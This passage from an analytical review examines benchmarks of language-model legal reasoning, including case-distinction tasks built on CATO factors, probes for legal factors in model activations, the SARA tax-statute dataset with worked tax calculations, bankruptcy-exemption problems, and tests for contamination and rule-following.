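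Each link in the hierarchy is strong or weak, and a path is strong only if all its links are strong. A factor's support for a concern or issue is effective unless an opposing factor in the same case blocks it, which happens when the supporting factor's path to that concern or issue is weak and the opposing factor's path is strong.

The remaining definitions compare the two cases:

- A lawyer can emphasise a distinction if it gives effective support to some concern or issue for which the other case has no effective support on the same side.
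- A lawyer can downplay it if the other case has a different factor that gives effective support to the same side on one of those concerns or issues.
- A distinction is significant if a lawyer can emphasise it and the opponent can't downplay it.

Suppose first that all the links in the example are strong. The defendant can emphasise the missing security measures, because nothing in the new case shows that the plaintiff tried to maintain secrecy. The unique product doesn't help the plaintiff on that issue, but it does one level up, on whether the information was a trade secret at all. The plaintiff can therefore downplay the missing measures, so the distinction is not significant.

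The answer changes if the unique product's path to the trade-secret issue is weak. Disclosure in negotiations, which favours the defendant, still has a strong path to that issue, so it blocks the unique product's support. The plaintiff has nothing else to replace that support, so the missing security measures become significant.

Task 3 asks for every significant distinction. With all the links strong, the defendant can also emphasise the possibility of reverse engineering, since the precedent has no factor suggesting that the information was available elsewhere. The plaintiff can reply that the precedent's plaintiff won despite disclosure in negotiations, which also counts against a trade secret. So neither distinction is significant, and the correct answer is an empty list.

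A lawyer might well object to that answer. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) describes a trade secret as valuable information whose owner has kept it secret. If the law requires both value and secrecy, a unique product can't make up for a failure to maintain secrecy. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) describes two ways to model this issue, as two conditions that must both hold or as a balance in which strength on one can offset weakness on the other. Downplaying at the level of the issue is closer to the balance. A student who argued that the plaintiff needed both would get no credit, even though that is a respectable legal answer.

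The paper is also inconsistent about one kind of distinction. When only the new case has the factor, the prompts tell the model to look for a substitute in the precedent, but in the appendix's worked example the substitute has to come from the new case itself. Suppose a plaintiff lost the precedent, and the new case has two factors, both missing from the precedent, showing that the defendant knew the information was confidential. Under the appendix's wording, each factor would downplay the other, leaving the plaintiff with no good reason to distinguish the precedent. An answer that Zhang and colleagues discuss in detail follows the prompts' version, which is more sensible.

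### How the models did

Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that sampled four factors per case from CATO's list to make 253 pairs of cases for each task. A second program, the symbolic solver, applied the definitions to find the correct answers. The models received the definitions, a list of steps to follow and one solved example. For Tasks 2 and 3, they also received the hierarchy as a text diagram. For Tasks 1 and 3, an answer earned credit only if it matched the solver's whole list, so a model that found three of four significant distinctions got no credit.

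Five of the six models were reasoning models, like o1. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent and the average number of reasoning tokens it used on right and wrong answers.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 2 tokens, right / wrong | Task 3 tokens, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 92.09 | 23.32 | 3,081 / 4,456 | 6,126 / 7,355 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 85.77 | 21.74 | 2,977 / 2,951 | 7,371 / 6,896 |
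| Qwen3, thinking | 100 | 78.66 | 33.99 | 9,246 / 10,872 | 15,393 / 16,134 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100 | 77.08 | 22.53 | 1,568 / 1,865 | 3,607 / 4,077 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 64.82 | 11.46 | 5,088 / 5,250 | 15,263 / 15,290 |
| Qwen3, non-thinking | 100 | 30.04 | 0.00 | none | none |

These models came out between May and August 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them, so the scores don't measure what AI can do now.

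Every model got every Task 1 question right. The reasoning models scored between 64.82% and 92.09% on Task 2, and between 11.46% and 33.99% on Task 3. Exact-match scoring explains part of the drop on Task 3, which Zhang and colleagues call a collapse. The thinking version of Qwen3 judged 78.66% of distinctions correctly on Task 2. At that rate, if its errors were independent, it would get four in a row right about 38% of the time, which is close to its actual Task 3 score.

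The same calculation doesn't explain GPT-5's result. At 92.09% accuracy per distinction, GPT-5 should get all four right about 72% of the time. Even with eight distinctions, the most that two four-factor cases can produce, it should succeed about 52% of the time, but it scored 23.32%. Either the Task 3 cases were harder, or GPT-5 was less accurate when it had to handle several distinctions at once. Marking each distinction separately would help to show which.

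Another reason Task 2 scores are hard to interpret is that the paper's description of the answer doesn't match the prompt in its appendix. The description requires two correct yes-or-no judgments, one on emphasising and one on downplaying, but the prompt calls for only one, on whether the distinction is significant. Random guessing would get about 25% right under the first format and 50% under the second. The non-thinking version of Qwen3 scored 30.04%, which is slightly better than guessing under the first format but much worse under the second.

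Zhang and colleagues put most weight on their finding that models used more reasoning when they answered wrongly. On Task 2, GPT-5 used 45% more tokens on its wrong answers. They suggest that models get caught in unproductive loops. The pattern is less consistent than they say, because Gemini 2.5 Pro used slightly fewer tokens on its wrong answers in both tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used almost the same number either way on Task 3. A simpler explanation is that hard questions take longer and are easier to get wrong. Running the same question many times and comparing the accuracy of long and short attempts would separate the two explanations.

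Reasoning seems to help a lot. The thinking version of Qwen3 scored 78.66% on Task 2, against 30.04% for the other version, and did best of all the models on Task 3. Zhang and colleagues compare its reasoning on one Task 3 question with that of gpt-oss-120b. Qwen3 repeated the definitions several times and checked each distinction at length. The shorter analysis from gpt-oss-120b missed that a factor in the precedent, the defendant's use of invasive techniques, supported the same issue as identical products did. It therefore called identical products a significant distinction, though an opponent could have downplayed it.

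That mistake is easy to locate because the solver works through the same definitions. But the solver gets every answer right without any knowledge of trade secrets, so a model could in principle do the same. Since the prompt supplies the definitions and the steps, Tasks 2 and 3, like rule-based exercises, may measure how carefully a model follows a complicated procedure more than how well it judges similarity.

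### Starting from prose

A law student works from a story rather than a list of factors. *Extracting and Applying Legal Rules from Precedent Cases* (Blass, 2023), a doctoral thesis at Northwestern University, starts with something closer to a story. Blass collected Illinois cases on intentional torts, which include Ms Reyes's claim for false imprisonment. A language program turns English statements of the facts into logical statements about who did what to whom. Nobody adds legal concepts by hand, whereas CATO's designers did.

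Blass's system then lines up one precedent with another and stores the structure they share as a schema. For example, a schema drawn from the hardware shop case and *Moss v. Harbor Books* might record that an employee saw a customer put goods away and then kept the customer in a room. Blass tried three ways of deciding a new case. The first reasons directly by analogy from earlier cases and schemas, the second draws an analogy from a schema and then reasons about whether it holds, and the third turns the schemas into logical rules and applies them.

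The third method is relevant to the dispute over whether courts reason by analogy or by rule, because the system learns its rules by making analogies. Blass found that these approaches can outperform off-the-shelf machine learning, and a person can inspect how they reached a result. The same system can also argue for either side. But the dataset simplifies the courts' wording, so the program does only part of the work of finding the relevant facts in a long, untidy opinion.

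Another kind of test requires the argument itself. A three-ply argument consists of an argument, a response and a rebuttal. In Desai and Ashley's simulated courtroom, Mason's lawyer first argues that Mason should win, as Boeing did, because both plaintiffs took security measures and both defendants knew the information was confidential. The student responds for the distillery. If the student cites the identical products, the lawyer can reply that they make Mason's case even stronger than Boeing's. If the student cites only the four real distinctions, the lawyer has no good rebuttal and can only say that *Boeing* isn't the only case in the brief.

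The student picks from a menu in CATO, so it is always clear which factors the response relies on. A language model writes freely, which makes checking harder. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 project of theirs that automates part of this checking for three-ply arguments written by models, measuring faithfulness and abstention. A faithful argument relies only on facts that the cases contain. An argument that Mason disclosed his recipe to outsiders would fail, because disclosure to outsiders happened in *Boeing* and not in his case. Abstention means declining to argue from precedents that have nothing useful in common with the new case. An argument can pass both checks and still be unpersuasive, so someone has to mark its quality separately.

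### Looking for factors inside models

If a model can recognise factors in prose, the numbers it computes as it reads should contain some trace of them. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) looked for such traces in three small open models (two versions of Qwen3 and one of Gemma 2).

One language model wrote short passages about business disputes, and others checked which of CATO's factors each passage contained. For instance, a passage might say that a company kept its specifications on a shared drive with no access controls, which is an example of the factor of taking no security measures. This left 6,992 passages with at least one factor and 901 with none. A person who checked 220 passages without seeing the labels agreed with the labels on 217.

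Zhang and Ashley then trained probes for each factor. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts whether the factor is present from a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes at each layer). They scored the probes by AUC, which is 1 if every passage with the factor ranks above every passage without it and 0.5 if the ranking is no better than chance. For each factor in each model, the best probe scored at least 0.998 on passages it had not been trained on.

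The probes' near-perfect scores don't show that the models understood the factors. A classifier that used only words and pairs of adjacent words also got near-perfect scores, so the probes may have picked up typical wording. Passages that change the legal facts but keep similar wording would be a better test. Zhang and Ashley suggest, for example, describing security measures taken by someone other than the plaintiff.

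They also used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activations as a combination of many learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. Classifiers using only five well-chosen features averaged about 0.99 across the factors, while those using five random features averaged between 0.53 and 0.58. In the smallest model, the best single feature was the same for two different factors: whether someone could reverse-engineer a product (F16) and whether the defendant actually had (F25). A lawyer has to distinguish the two, because a defendant who bribed an employee for a formula didn't reverse-engineer it, even if a competent chemist could have.

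One shared feature doesn't prove that the model confuses the two factors, since it may tell them apart using other features. The probes also don't show that a model uses this information when it compares cases. To find out, researchers would have to suppress or amplify a feature and see whether the model's answers changed. Zhang and Ashley leave this for later work.

### What supplying the factors leaves out

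In the hardware shop exercise, the student has to work out that the clerk's failure to check the tape measure matters and that the paint on it hardly does. This is arguably most of what the exercise requires. If a test supplies the factors, the model doesn't have to identify them or work out which side each fact helps. Aleven and Ashley acknowledged in 1995 that lawyers have no fixed vocabulary of factors and can invent their own terms for the facts that matter.

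Their students sometimes made better arguments than CATO's factors allowed. In one problem, based on a case involving Motorola, the defendant relied on *Eaton*, an earlier case won by the defendant in that case. CATO would have distinguished *Eaton* because reverse engineering could have revealed the secret there but not in Motorola's case, and because Motorola's rival had bribed Motorola's employees. The students rejected both grounds. They argued that competitors in both cases already knew the information, so it hardly mattered whether anyone could also have reverse-engineered it. They also argued that the "bribes" were salaries and bonuses, which a company might offer simply because it wanted skilled workers.

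The first argument probably fits Zhang and colleagues' definitions, because competitors' knowledge is another reason to think that the information was available, and a lawyer could use it to downplay the distinction. The second argument doesn't fit, because the students were disputing whether the bribery factor applied at all, and a model that is told the factor applies can't dispute that and still match the solver's answer.

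Supplying the factors is useful because it shows where a model goes wrong. If a model reads two long opinions and draws a bad analogy, it may have misread a fact, missed a factor, misidentified which side the factor helps, or misjudged its importance. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the perfect scores on Task 1 rule out difficulty finding the differences between two lists, so the errors on Tasks 2 and 3 must come from later steps. Teachers simplify cases for similar reasons. Aleven and Ashley, in *An Instructional Environment for Practicing Argumentation Skills*, say that an abstract version of a case helps students reason about its text.

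A low score on the later tasks therefore suggests that a model has trouble following the hierarchy, but a high score would be little evidence that it could find the factors itself. Researchers could test that ability by giving a model the same pairs of cases twice, once as stories and once as lists of factors. If it scored much lower on the stories, most of the difficulty would lie in finding the factors.

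## Tests of applying statutes to facts

Statutes are easier than precedents to turn into questions with one correct answer, because a legislature has written the rule down. A tax statute defines many of its terms, lists its exceptions and sets the rates, so a program can sometimes apply it to the facts and calculate a dollar amount. The main tests of statutory reasoning use this kind of law. They cover much of what lawyers do with a statute but leave out arguments about what its words mean, which workbook exercises often include.

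### How SARA works

Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2020), in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering*, introduced the StAtutory Reasoning Assessment (SARA). They took nine sections of the US tax code, on topics such as tax rates, marriage, dependents, deductions and employment, and cut them to about 16 pages. They also dropped references to law outside the nine sections and removed ambiguities. Then they wrote 376 short cases about people named Alice, Bob, Charlie and Dan, and a law professor checked the cases.

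Of the 376 cases, 276 are entailment items, in which the system must decide whether a statement follows from a statute and a set of facts. Holzenberger and colleagues wrote them in pairs, with one case where a subsection applies and one where it doesn't, so a system that guesses gets about half of them right. In the other 100, the system must calculate how much tax someone owes. The researchers made these by combining entailment cases at random and fixing any inconsistencies by hand.

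They also translated all the statutes and cases by hand into Prolog, a programming language for logic. A sentence about a wedding becomes a record of a marriage, with two people and a start date. Each subsection becomes a rule that the computer can check against these records. The program can't read English, but it answers every question correctly, which shows that logic and arithmetic are enough to solve SARA once a person has interpreted the text.

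### An entailment item

*Statutory Reasoning* (Holzenberger 2021) includes a test item about a widow. Alice married Bob in 2008, and they had a son, Charlie, born in 2004. Bob died in October 2016. In 2017, Alice and Charlie lived in a house that Alice maintained, and Charlie had no income. The question is whether section 2(a)(1), which defines a "surviving spouse", applies to Alice in 2017. A surviving spouse can use the same tax rates as a married couple filing together.

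| Condition | How the facts meet it |
|---|---|
| Her spouse died in one of the two years before the tax year | Bob died in 2016, and the tax year is 2017 |
| Her household is the main home of a dependent | Charlie lives there, and section 152 defines "dependent" |
| The dependent is her child or stepchild | Charlie is her son |
| She can take a deduction for the dependent | Section 151 allows one for Charlie |
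| She pays more than half the cost of the household | Alice maintains the house |

All five conditions hold, so the answer is yes. To reach that answer, a reader has to follow references to two other sections and ignore irrelevant facts, including Alice's income and a large gift to charity. The reader also needs a little common sense for the last row, since the facts don't include Alice's share of the costs.

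Section 2(a)(2) adds exceptions. For example, a widow who remarries before the end of the year is not a surviving spouse. This item covers only paragraph (1), so the exceptions can't change the answer. They would matter if the question were whether Alice is a surviving spouse, and the facts leave out whether she remarried. Prolog treats anything it can't prove as false, so the program would treat her as not having remarried. A careful student would probably also assume she hadn't, but would state the assumption.

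In another item about the same paragraph, Alice lives with her father, and nothing suggests that she ever had a husband who died. Either reason is enough to make the answer no, so a system could get full credit by recognizing only that a father is not a son, without checking whether Alice was a widow.

### A tax calculation

OpenAI used one of the tax items to demonstrate GPT-4 in a March 2023 livestream (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023, *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?*). The task is to calculate how much tax a married couple, Alice and Bob, owe for 2018. Their son Charlie was born in 2017. He lives with Alice, and Bob lives elsewhere. Alice pays 40% of the costs of the home she shares with Charlie, and Bob pays 60%. In 2018 Alice earned $36,991 and Bob earned $41,990. They file a joint return and take the standard deduction.

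1. The first step is to check that they count as married. Section 7703 treats some married people who live apart as unmarried, which might seem to cover Alice. But the exception applies only to someone who files a separate return and pays more than half the cost of the home. Alice does neither, so the couple count as married.
2. The second step is to find their taxable income. Section 1, which sets the rates, uses the term "taxable income" without mentioning that section 63 defines it. The couple earned $78,981 between them. Section 63 gives them a standard deduction of $24,000, because a special rule raises the deduction for 2018 to 2025. Section 151 would normally allow a further deduction for each member of the family, but it sets the amount to zero for those same years. That leaves $54,981.
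3. The third step is to apply the rate. For a couple with taxable income between $36,900 and $89,150, the tax is $5,535 plus 28% of the amount above $36,900.

The tax is therefore

5,535 + 0.28 × (54,981 − 36,900) = $10,597.68,

which SARA rounds to $10,598. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the difficulty lies in finding the right provisions and noticing which years they cover.

GPT-4 also answered $10,597.68, and OpenAI's presenter treated this as a success. But a real couple would have owed $6,216.72, because SARA's edited statutes leave out the lower tax rates that applied in 2018. A correct answer on SARA can therefore be wrong under actual law. When Blair-Stanek and colleagues added the missing subsection to the prompt, GPT-4 switched to the lower figure, which suggests that it was using the statutes in the prompt and not just repeating an answer it had seen.

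### Scores from 2020 to 2026

In 2020, Holzenberger and colleagues tested language models that were much smaller than today's. On entailment items, the models did about as well as guessing, and removing the statute from the input made little difference, so they weren't using it. Researchers have since tested much stronger models, though not always on the same items or with the same marking. The GPT-3 result below is from *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023), the GPT-5 result is from *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026), and the GPT-5 mini result is from *Solving Versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026).

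| System | Items | What counted as right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models of 2020 | 100 entailment | Correct label | 47–55% |
| Best system before GPT-3 | 100 entailment | Correct label | 59% |
| GPT-3 | 100 entailment | Correct label | 71% |
| GPT-4 | 276 entailment | Correct label | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 100 tax | Within $1 | 31% |
| GPT-4 | 100 tax | Within 10% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 100 tax | Correct to the nearest dollar | 76% |
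| GPT-5 mini | 91 tax | Within 10% | 96.7% |

GPT-3 scored 71% with the best of ten prompting methods and 38% with the worst, so part of its lead over the earlier system may be luck. The 71% also doesn't show that GPT-3 was better than GPT-4, because GPT-4 answered a larger set of items with a different prompt.

GPT-4's mistakes were often simple misreadings. Under section 151(b), a taxpayer can claim an exemption for a spouse only if the two do not file jointly. In one item, Alice and Bob filed jointly, and GPT-4 gave that as a reason to allow the exemption. Blair-Stanek and colleagues checked the 22 tax answers that were off by at least 10% and found that every error came from misreading the statutes rather than from arithmetic. They did not check another 45 answers that were off by more than a dollar but less than 10%, so some of those could contain arithmetic errors.

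The tax scores have risen a lot since then. Sadowski and Chudziak found that four models that reason step by step scored between 89.4% and 96.7%. Two others, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored only 29.7% and 17.9%. They ran in a mode that answers directly, and the required format allowed only a single number, so they couldn't write out their working. Their low scores are therefore weak evidence that they couldn't read the statutes. The 10% margin is also generous for a tax bill. An answer could be more than $1,000 off the $10,598 that Alice and Bob owe and still count as right. With a 1% margin, GPT-5 mini's score falls to 87.9%.

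Whole tax returns are harder than SARA's short cases. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) tested models on complete returns, where one wrong line can make the lines that depend on it wrong. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 81.22% of lines right but only 32.35% of returns entirely right. *Law And Order* (October 2026) reported scores for GPT-6 on tax returns from 38.0% to 88.0%, depending on the measure.

### Translating the law into a program

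Since SARA's Prolog program makes no errors, a language model might do better by writing such a program than by working out the tax itself. Jurayj and colleagues tested this by comparing three methods on the 100 tax items. In the first, the direct method, the model reads the statutes and the facts and gives an amount. In the second, it translates the relevant statutes and the facts into Prolog, and a computer runs the result. In the third, it gets a human translation of the statutes and five similar cases translated by people, and translates only the new facts. If the program fails or runs for more than ten seconds, the system abstains.

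They then put a price on each result, as if a company used the system to prepare tax returns and had to pay for its mistakes:

- If the answer is too high, the cost is the whole amount overpaid.
- If it is too low by more than $5,000 and by more than 10% of the correct tax, the cost is 20% of the shortfall. This is based on a real penalty in US tax law.
- If it is too low by less than that, the cost is zero.
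- If the system abstains, the cost is $270, the average amount that Americans spend on filing their taxes.

Alice and Bob owe $10,598. An answer $2,000 too high would cost $2,000, one $2,000 too low would cost nothing, and one $6,000 too low would cost $1,200. Abstaining every time would cost $270 per case, so a system is useful only if its average cost per case is lower.

| Model and method | Right | Wrong | No answer | Average cost |
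|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, direct | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| GPT-5, translates statutes and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 | $122.72 |
| GPT-5, translates facts only | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
| o3, direct | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,431.84 |
| o3, translates statutes and facts | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47.43 |
| o3, translates facts only | 81 | 13 | 6 | $60.26 |
| GPT-4.1, direct | 48 | 52 | 0 | $532.84 |
| GPT-4.1, translates statutes and facts | 39 | 31 | 30 | $228.89 |
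| GPT-4.1, translates facts only | 87 | 8 | 5 | $247.99 |

Translating both the statutes and the facts into a program helped o3 but gave GPT-5 fewer right answers. It still lowered GPT-5's cost, because GPT-5 abstained on many questions it had answered wrongly without the translation, and abstaining costs less than a big mistake. A person can also inspect the program to see how it reached the amount. The method still produced wrong answers, because a program can run even when a statute has been mistranslated.

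The third method gave the best results for GPT-5 and the most correct answers for all three models. With this method, however, people have already interpreted the statute, and the model only has to record the facts in the format the program requires. This could be useful in practice, since some governments and companies already write tax law as code, but writing that code takes a lot of work. According to *Law And Order*, the free tax package OpenTaxSolver uses 2,441 lines of code for the main US income tax form alone.

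Reasoning models were often worse at this narrower task. DeepSeek-V3, for example, got 78 cases right, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built from it, got 40. But when the models calculated the tax directly, R1 got 74 right and V3 got 22. Jurayj and colleagues suggest that training a model to reason at length may make it worse at copying the pattern of the examples.

Ranking systems by cost can give a different order than ranking them by the number of right answers. With the direct method, o3 got eight more cases right than GPT-4.1 but cost twelve times as much, so some of its mistakes must have been huge overpayments. A few such mistakes can determine the average, which makes many of the costs very uncertain. For example, the 90% interval for GPT-5's direct method is $299 plus or minus $288.

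Jurayj and colleagues also tried accepting an answer only when two attempts agreed. For GPT-5 with the human-made statutes, this cut the wrong answers from nine to six but raised the average cost from $15.78 to $29.28. Abstentions account for nearly all of both figures. The nine wrong answers cost only $228 in total, and the remaining six cost the same, so the three that the check removed must have been free. Meanwhile, five more abstentions added $1,350. (The paper's discussion credits the $15.78 to the version with the check, but ten abstentions alone would bring the average to $27.)

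The formula assigns no cost to small underpayments, so a system that took $4,000 off every large bill would get all of those bills wrong without raising its calculated cost. The formula is a reasonable way to estimate some of the financial risks of using a system, but a poor measure of how well the system reads the law.

### Facts that contradict each other

SARA's facts are consistent, but real clients leave things out and contradict themselves. Sadowski and Chudziak made 78 cases that lacked a number the calculation needed, such as someone's income, and 108 with an added sentence that contradicted a fact about marriage, filing status or children. They told the models to return no answer if the facts didn't determine one.

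In one case, Alice earned $39,212 in 2017, and she and Bob filed separately. GPT-5 mini correctly calculated her tax as $6,621. When Sadowski and Chudziak removed her income, the model gave no answer. When they instead added a sentence saying that the couple filed jointly, it returned $6,621 again, with no sign that anything was wrong.

They then gave the same models the same cases but asked only whether the facts were complete and consistent. The table shows the results, in per cent, on the contradictory cases for the four models that did well on ordinary cases.

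| Model | Gave no answer when solving | Gave the original answer when solving | Reported a contradiction when checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1.2 | 74.7 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 14.8 | 63.3 | 75.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.6 | 76.2 | 79.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.0 | 67.6 | 83.0 |

The six models could find most of the contradictions but rarely acted on them while calculating. A system that made the extra check and withheld its answer when it found a contradiction would have abstained on 70% to 83% of the contradictory cases, depending on the model. It would have lost at most about five percentage points of accuracy on ordinary cases.

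The checking question gives the models a hint, because it asks about consistency and offers "contradiction" as a possible reply. Even with this hint, they reported contradictions in at most 5.5% of ordinary cases. The solving format also allowed only a number or no answer, so a model that noticed the conflict could not, as a student could, calculate the tax both ways and explain that the client must confirm which return the couple filed.

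Some of the contradictions were less clear than others. The four models caught at least 94% of conflicts between filing jointly and filing separately, but only 30% to 59% of those about the number of dependents. Many of the conflicts about dependents paired a statement that someone had a child with a statement that the person had no dependents. Both can be true, because a child counts as a dependent only if certain conditions hold. Failing to flag such a pair may therefore reflect a better reading of the law than flagging it.

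The models also judged that 80% of the ordinary cases had missing facts. They pointed out, for example, that a case didn't mention the taxpayer's age or whether they were blind, both of which can affect the deduction. SARA's program assumes that anything unstated is false, whereas a tax adviser would ask about the missing facts. These replies therefore look wrong only if the models should have made the same assumption.

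### Bankruptcy problems with adjustable difficulty

SARA has a fixed set of hand-written cases, so it is hard to tell which feature of a difficult case caused a model to fail. *OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that generates new problems and lets researchers change one feature at a time. The problems concern bankruptcy exemptions, which let people who can't pay their debts keep some of their property.

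A debtor's lawyer must determine which state's law applies, which depends on where the debtor lived in the 730 days before filing for bankruptcy. Then the lawyer matches each asset to the exemptions that cover it, finds how much each exemption protects, and divides the protection among the assets. Suppose the law protects up to $4,450 in one vehicle and up to $1,500 in property of any kind, and a debtor has a car worth $5,000 and a piano worth $1,500. The second exemption could cover the last $550 of the car or the whole piano, but not both, so creditors can reach $550 of the debtor's property.

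Servantez and colleagues labelled over 500 assets by hand and encoded federal exemptions and those of five states. A program uses this information to generate the facts and calculate the answers. The researchers tested 13 models on problems at three levels. GPT-5's F1 scores are below. F1 falls when a model misses a correct item or adds a wrong one, and a perfect score is 1.

| Task | Basic | Intermediate | Advanced |
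|---|---|---|---|
| Find which state or federal exemptions are available | 0.884 | 0.743 | 0.612 |
| Match assets to exemptions | 0.924 | 0.744 | 0.554 |
| Find how much each exemption protects | 0.893 | 0.635 | 0.496 |
| Calculate the smallest unprotected amount | 0.893 | 0.733 | 0.558 |
| Write the best plan, asset by asset | 0.933 | 0.744 | 0.404 |

None of the 13 models scored above 0.63 on any advanced task. All of them came out in 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better. The advanced problems have more assets, former homes, states and irrelevant information, so these scores alone can't show what caused the drop.

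In the single-feature tests, GPT-5 scored 1.00 on the first task when the debtor had lived in one place and 0.693 when the debtor had lived in four. Increasing the number of assets from two to eight lowered its score for the full plan by just 0.034. GPT-5 was therefore much better at dividing up exemptions than at deciding which state's law applied. In a separate test, telling it which exemptions were available raised its score for calculating the unprotected amount from 0.650 to 0.917.

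Irrelevant facts lowered o3's score for calculating the unprotected amount from 0.868 to 0.764, but its score for the full plan fell from 0.876 to 0.148. One possible reason is that a plan has to be valid as a whole, so a single wrong entry could invalidate an otherwise good answer. Some of these facts also raise a legal question. In one problem, a savings account in the debtor's name holds a gift that belongs to the debtor's teenage nephew. To leave it out of the plan, a model has to determine who owns the money.

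This design gives much better evidence about difficulty than Peoples's three statutory exercises, which differed in many ways at once. But Servantez and colleagues had to leave out law that a program can't apply mechanically, such as exemptions that depend on subjective standards like whether the debtor's property is "reasonably necessary".

### When the meaning of a phrase is in dispute

Students doing the statutory exercises in Hill and Vukadin's workbook argue about unclear phrases, using cases and sometimes legislative history (documents from the making of a statute, such as committee reports). In the hardware shop exercise, the clerk hung up on a recorded message. The shop could hold Ms Reyes beyond thirty minutes only if the clerk had still done enough to "call the police".

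Suppose the exercise adds two invented sources. In an earlier case, a court held that a shopkeeper who got an engaged tone had not called the police, because no officer knew that anyone was waiting. But according to a committee report, the legislature added the subsection to help shops in rural areas, where the police are slow to answer. Ms Reyes's lawyer would argue that no officer knew about her either. The shop's lawyer would distinguish the case because the clerk got through to the police station. He or she would also cite the report to argue that a slow response shouldn't count against the shop. Ms Reyes's lawyer could reply that the clerk didn't wait for a response at all. Ms Reyes's argument is probably stronger, but a student could write a good answer for either side.

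This exercise wouldn't work in SARA's format. To enter the facts in a Prolog program, someone would have to record either that the clerk called the police or that the clerk didn't. That choice would settle the dispute before the program ran, leaving the program only to apply the thirty-minute limit, which it could do perfectly.

Real disputes can depend on the meaning of words that seem even plainer. In *Nix v. Hedden*, the US Supreme Court had to decide whether tomatoes were "vegetables" under a customs statute, as Blair-Stanek and colleagues note. Holzenberger and colleagues acknowledge that SARA covers only one aspect of legal reasoning and leaves out the interpretation of regulations and earlier decisions. *LegalBench* nevertheless lists both kinds of SARA item under "interpretation" (Hazy Research, *sara entailment*; Hazy Research, *sara numeric*). A high score in that category could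 therefore include many answers that required no choice between competing meanings.

The formats test different parts of statutory reasoning:

| Format | Following the statute's structure | Calculating | Interpreting disputed words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARA entailment items | Yes | Often | No |
| SARA tax items, answered directly | Yes | Yes | No |
| SARA tax items, translating facts only | Mostly done by people | Done by the program | No |
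| OpenExempt | Yes | Yes, in most tasks | No |
| Workbook exercise with cases or history | Usually | Sometimes | Yes |

Even the first three formats require some understanding of ordinary English, such as knowing that if Alice "maintains" a house, she pays for it. But the question writers chose wording they expected readers to understand the same way, so a system can do well on these tests by keeping track of definitions, exceptions and dates. To interpret "call the police", it has to argue for one meaning over another, using the statute's purpose and how courts have read it.

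Skill at interpreting statutes doesn't guarantee skill at applying them either. A student might argue well about the abandoned phone call and still miss the word "not" in section 151(b), as GPT-4 did, or apply a deduction for the wrong year. Even closely related skills within SARA don't always go together. DeepSeek-R1 was much better than DeepSeek-V3 at calculating a tax bill but much worse at translating the facts for a program that would calculate it.

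## Separating reasoning from remembered law

An AI system may get a legal exercise right because its training data included the exercise, its answer or the law it uses. Such contamination threatens construct validity, because a model that answers from memory may not be doing the reasoning that the test is meant to measure. Law is especially prone to contamination because statutes and court opinions are public and other documents often quote them.

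### The exercise, the answer and the law

A model may have memorised the exercise, its sample answer or the law it uses. Remembering the exercise helps least, since a model that has read Ms Reyes's story before still has to decide whether forty minutes was too long. Remembering the sample answer helps more, because the model can repeat its arguments and a marker who compares answers with the sample will reward the match. Remembered law is the hardest to rule out, because it helps even with a new exercise. Many American states let shops detain suspected thieves for a reasonable time, so a model could probably write a sensible answer about Ms Reyes even if the prompt left out the rule.

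The workbook by Hill and Vukadin includes annotated sample answers to the even-numbered exercises, but the answers to the odd-numbered ones appear only in a separate teacher's manual. This split would allow a simple test for leaked answers, which is proposed here and is not an established method. A researcher would give a model the 91 main exercises, 46 even and 45 odd, and markers would grade its answers without knowing which were odd or even. Odd and even exercises alternate within each level, so the two sets should be about equally hard. If the model did clearly better on the even ones, the printed answers probably helped it.

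The test would miss small leaks. If marks out of 100 had a standard deviation of 15, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 3, so an advantage of two or three marks would look like chance. Equal scores wouldn't prove that a model hadn't seen the answers, because teacher's manuals leak too and it may have seen both sets. Checking whether a model's answers share unusual phrases with the samples would provide further evidence. Peoples's instruction not to train on his prompts couldn't undo any earlier exposure.

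Another option is to disguise the material. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025) replaced case names and citations with fictitious ones, then tested whether models could still identify what the court had decided. The models still did well, with a macro F1 (an F1 score averaged across the answer categories) of 0.728, which makes it less likely that they were just relying on remembered citations. But the rest of the text kept its meaning, so a model might still have recognised a case from its facts.

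### Changing the rule and keeping the facts

If a model is applying the rule in the prompt, changing the rule should sometimes change its answer. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) asked five open models whether cases from 20 areas of regulation and platform policy, such as data protection and finance, complied with a given rule. The researchers then deleted the rule, swapped it for one from another area, or reversed its obligations by changing "must" to "must not".

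Across all the models, deleting the rule changed only 5.3% of verdicts, reversing it changed 7.0% and swapping it changed 8.2%. The four general-purpose models were right 90% to 92% of the time with the rule, and removing it changed their accuracy by no more than four percentage points.

This doesn't prove that the models ignored the rules. A company that secretly sells its customers' medical records has almost certainly broken any data protection rule, so a model can get the case right without reading the rule. For each general-purpose model, Sadhu and colleagues found between 94 and 187 cases that it got right with the rule and wrong without it. They report that the models track the rule closely in these cases, but that is partly because they selected cases where deleting the rule had changed the verdict. The overall result still matters for test design, because high accuracy on easy cases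 is no evidence that a model read the rule.

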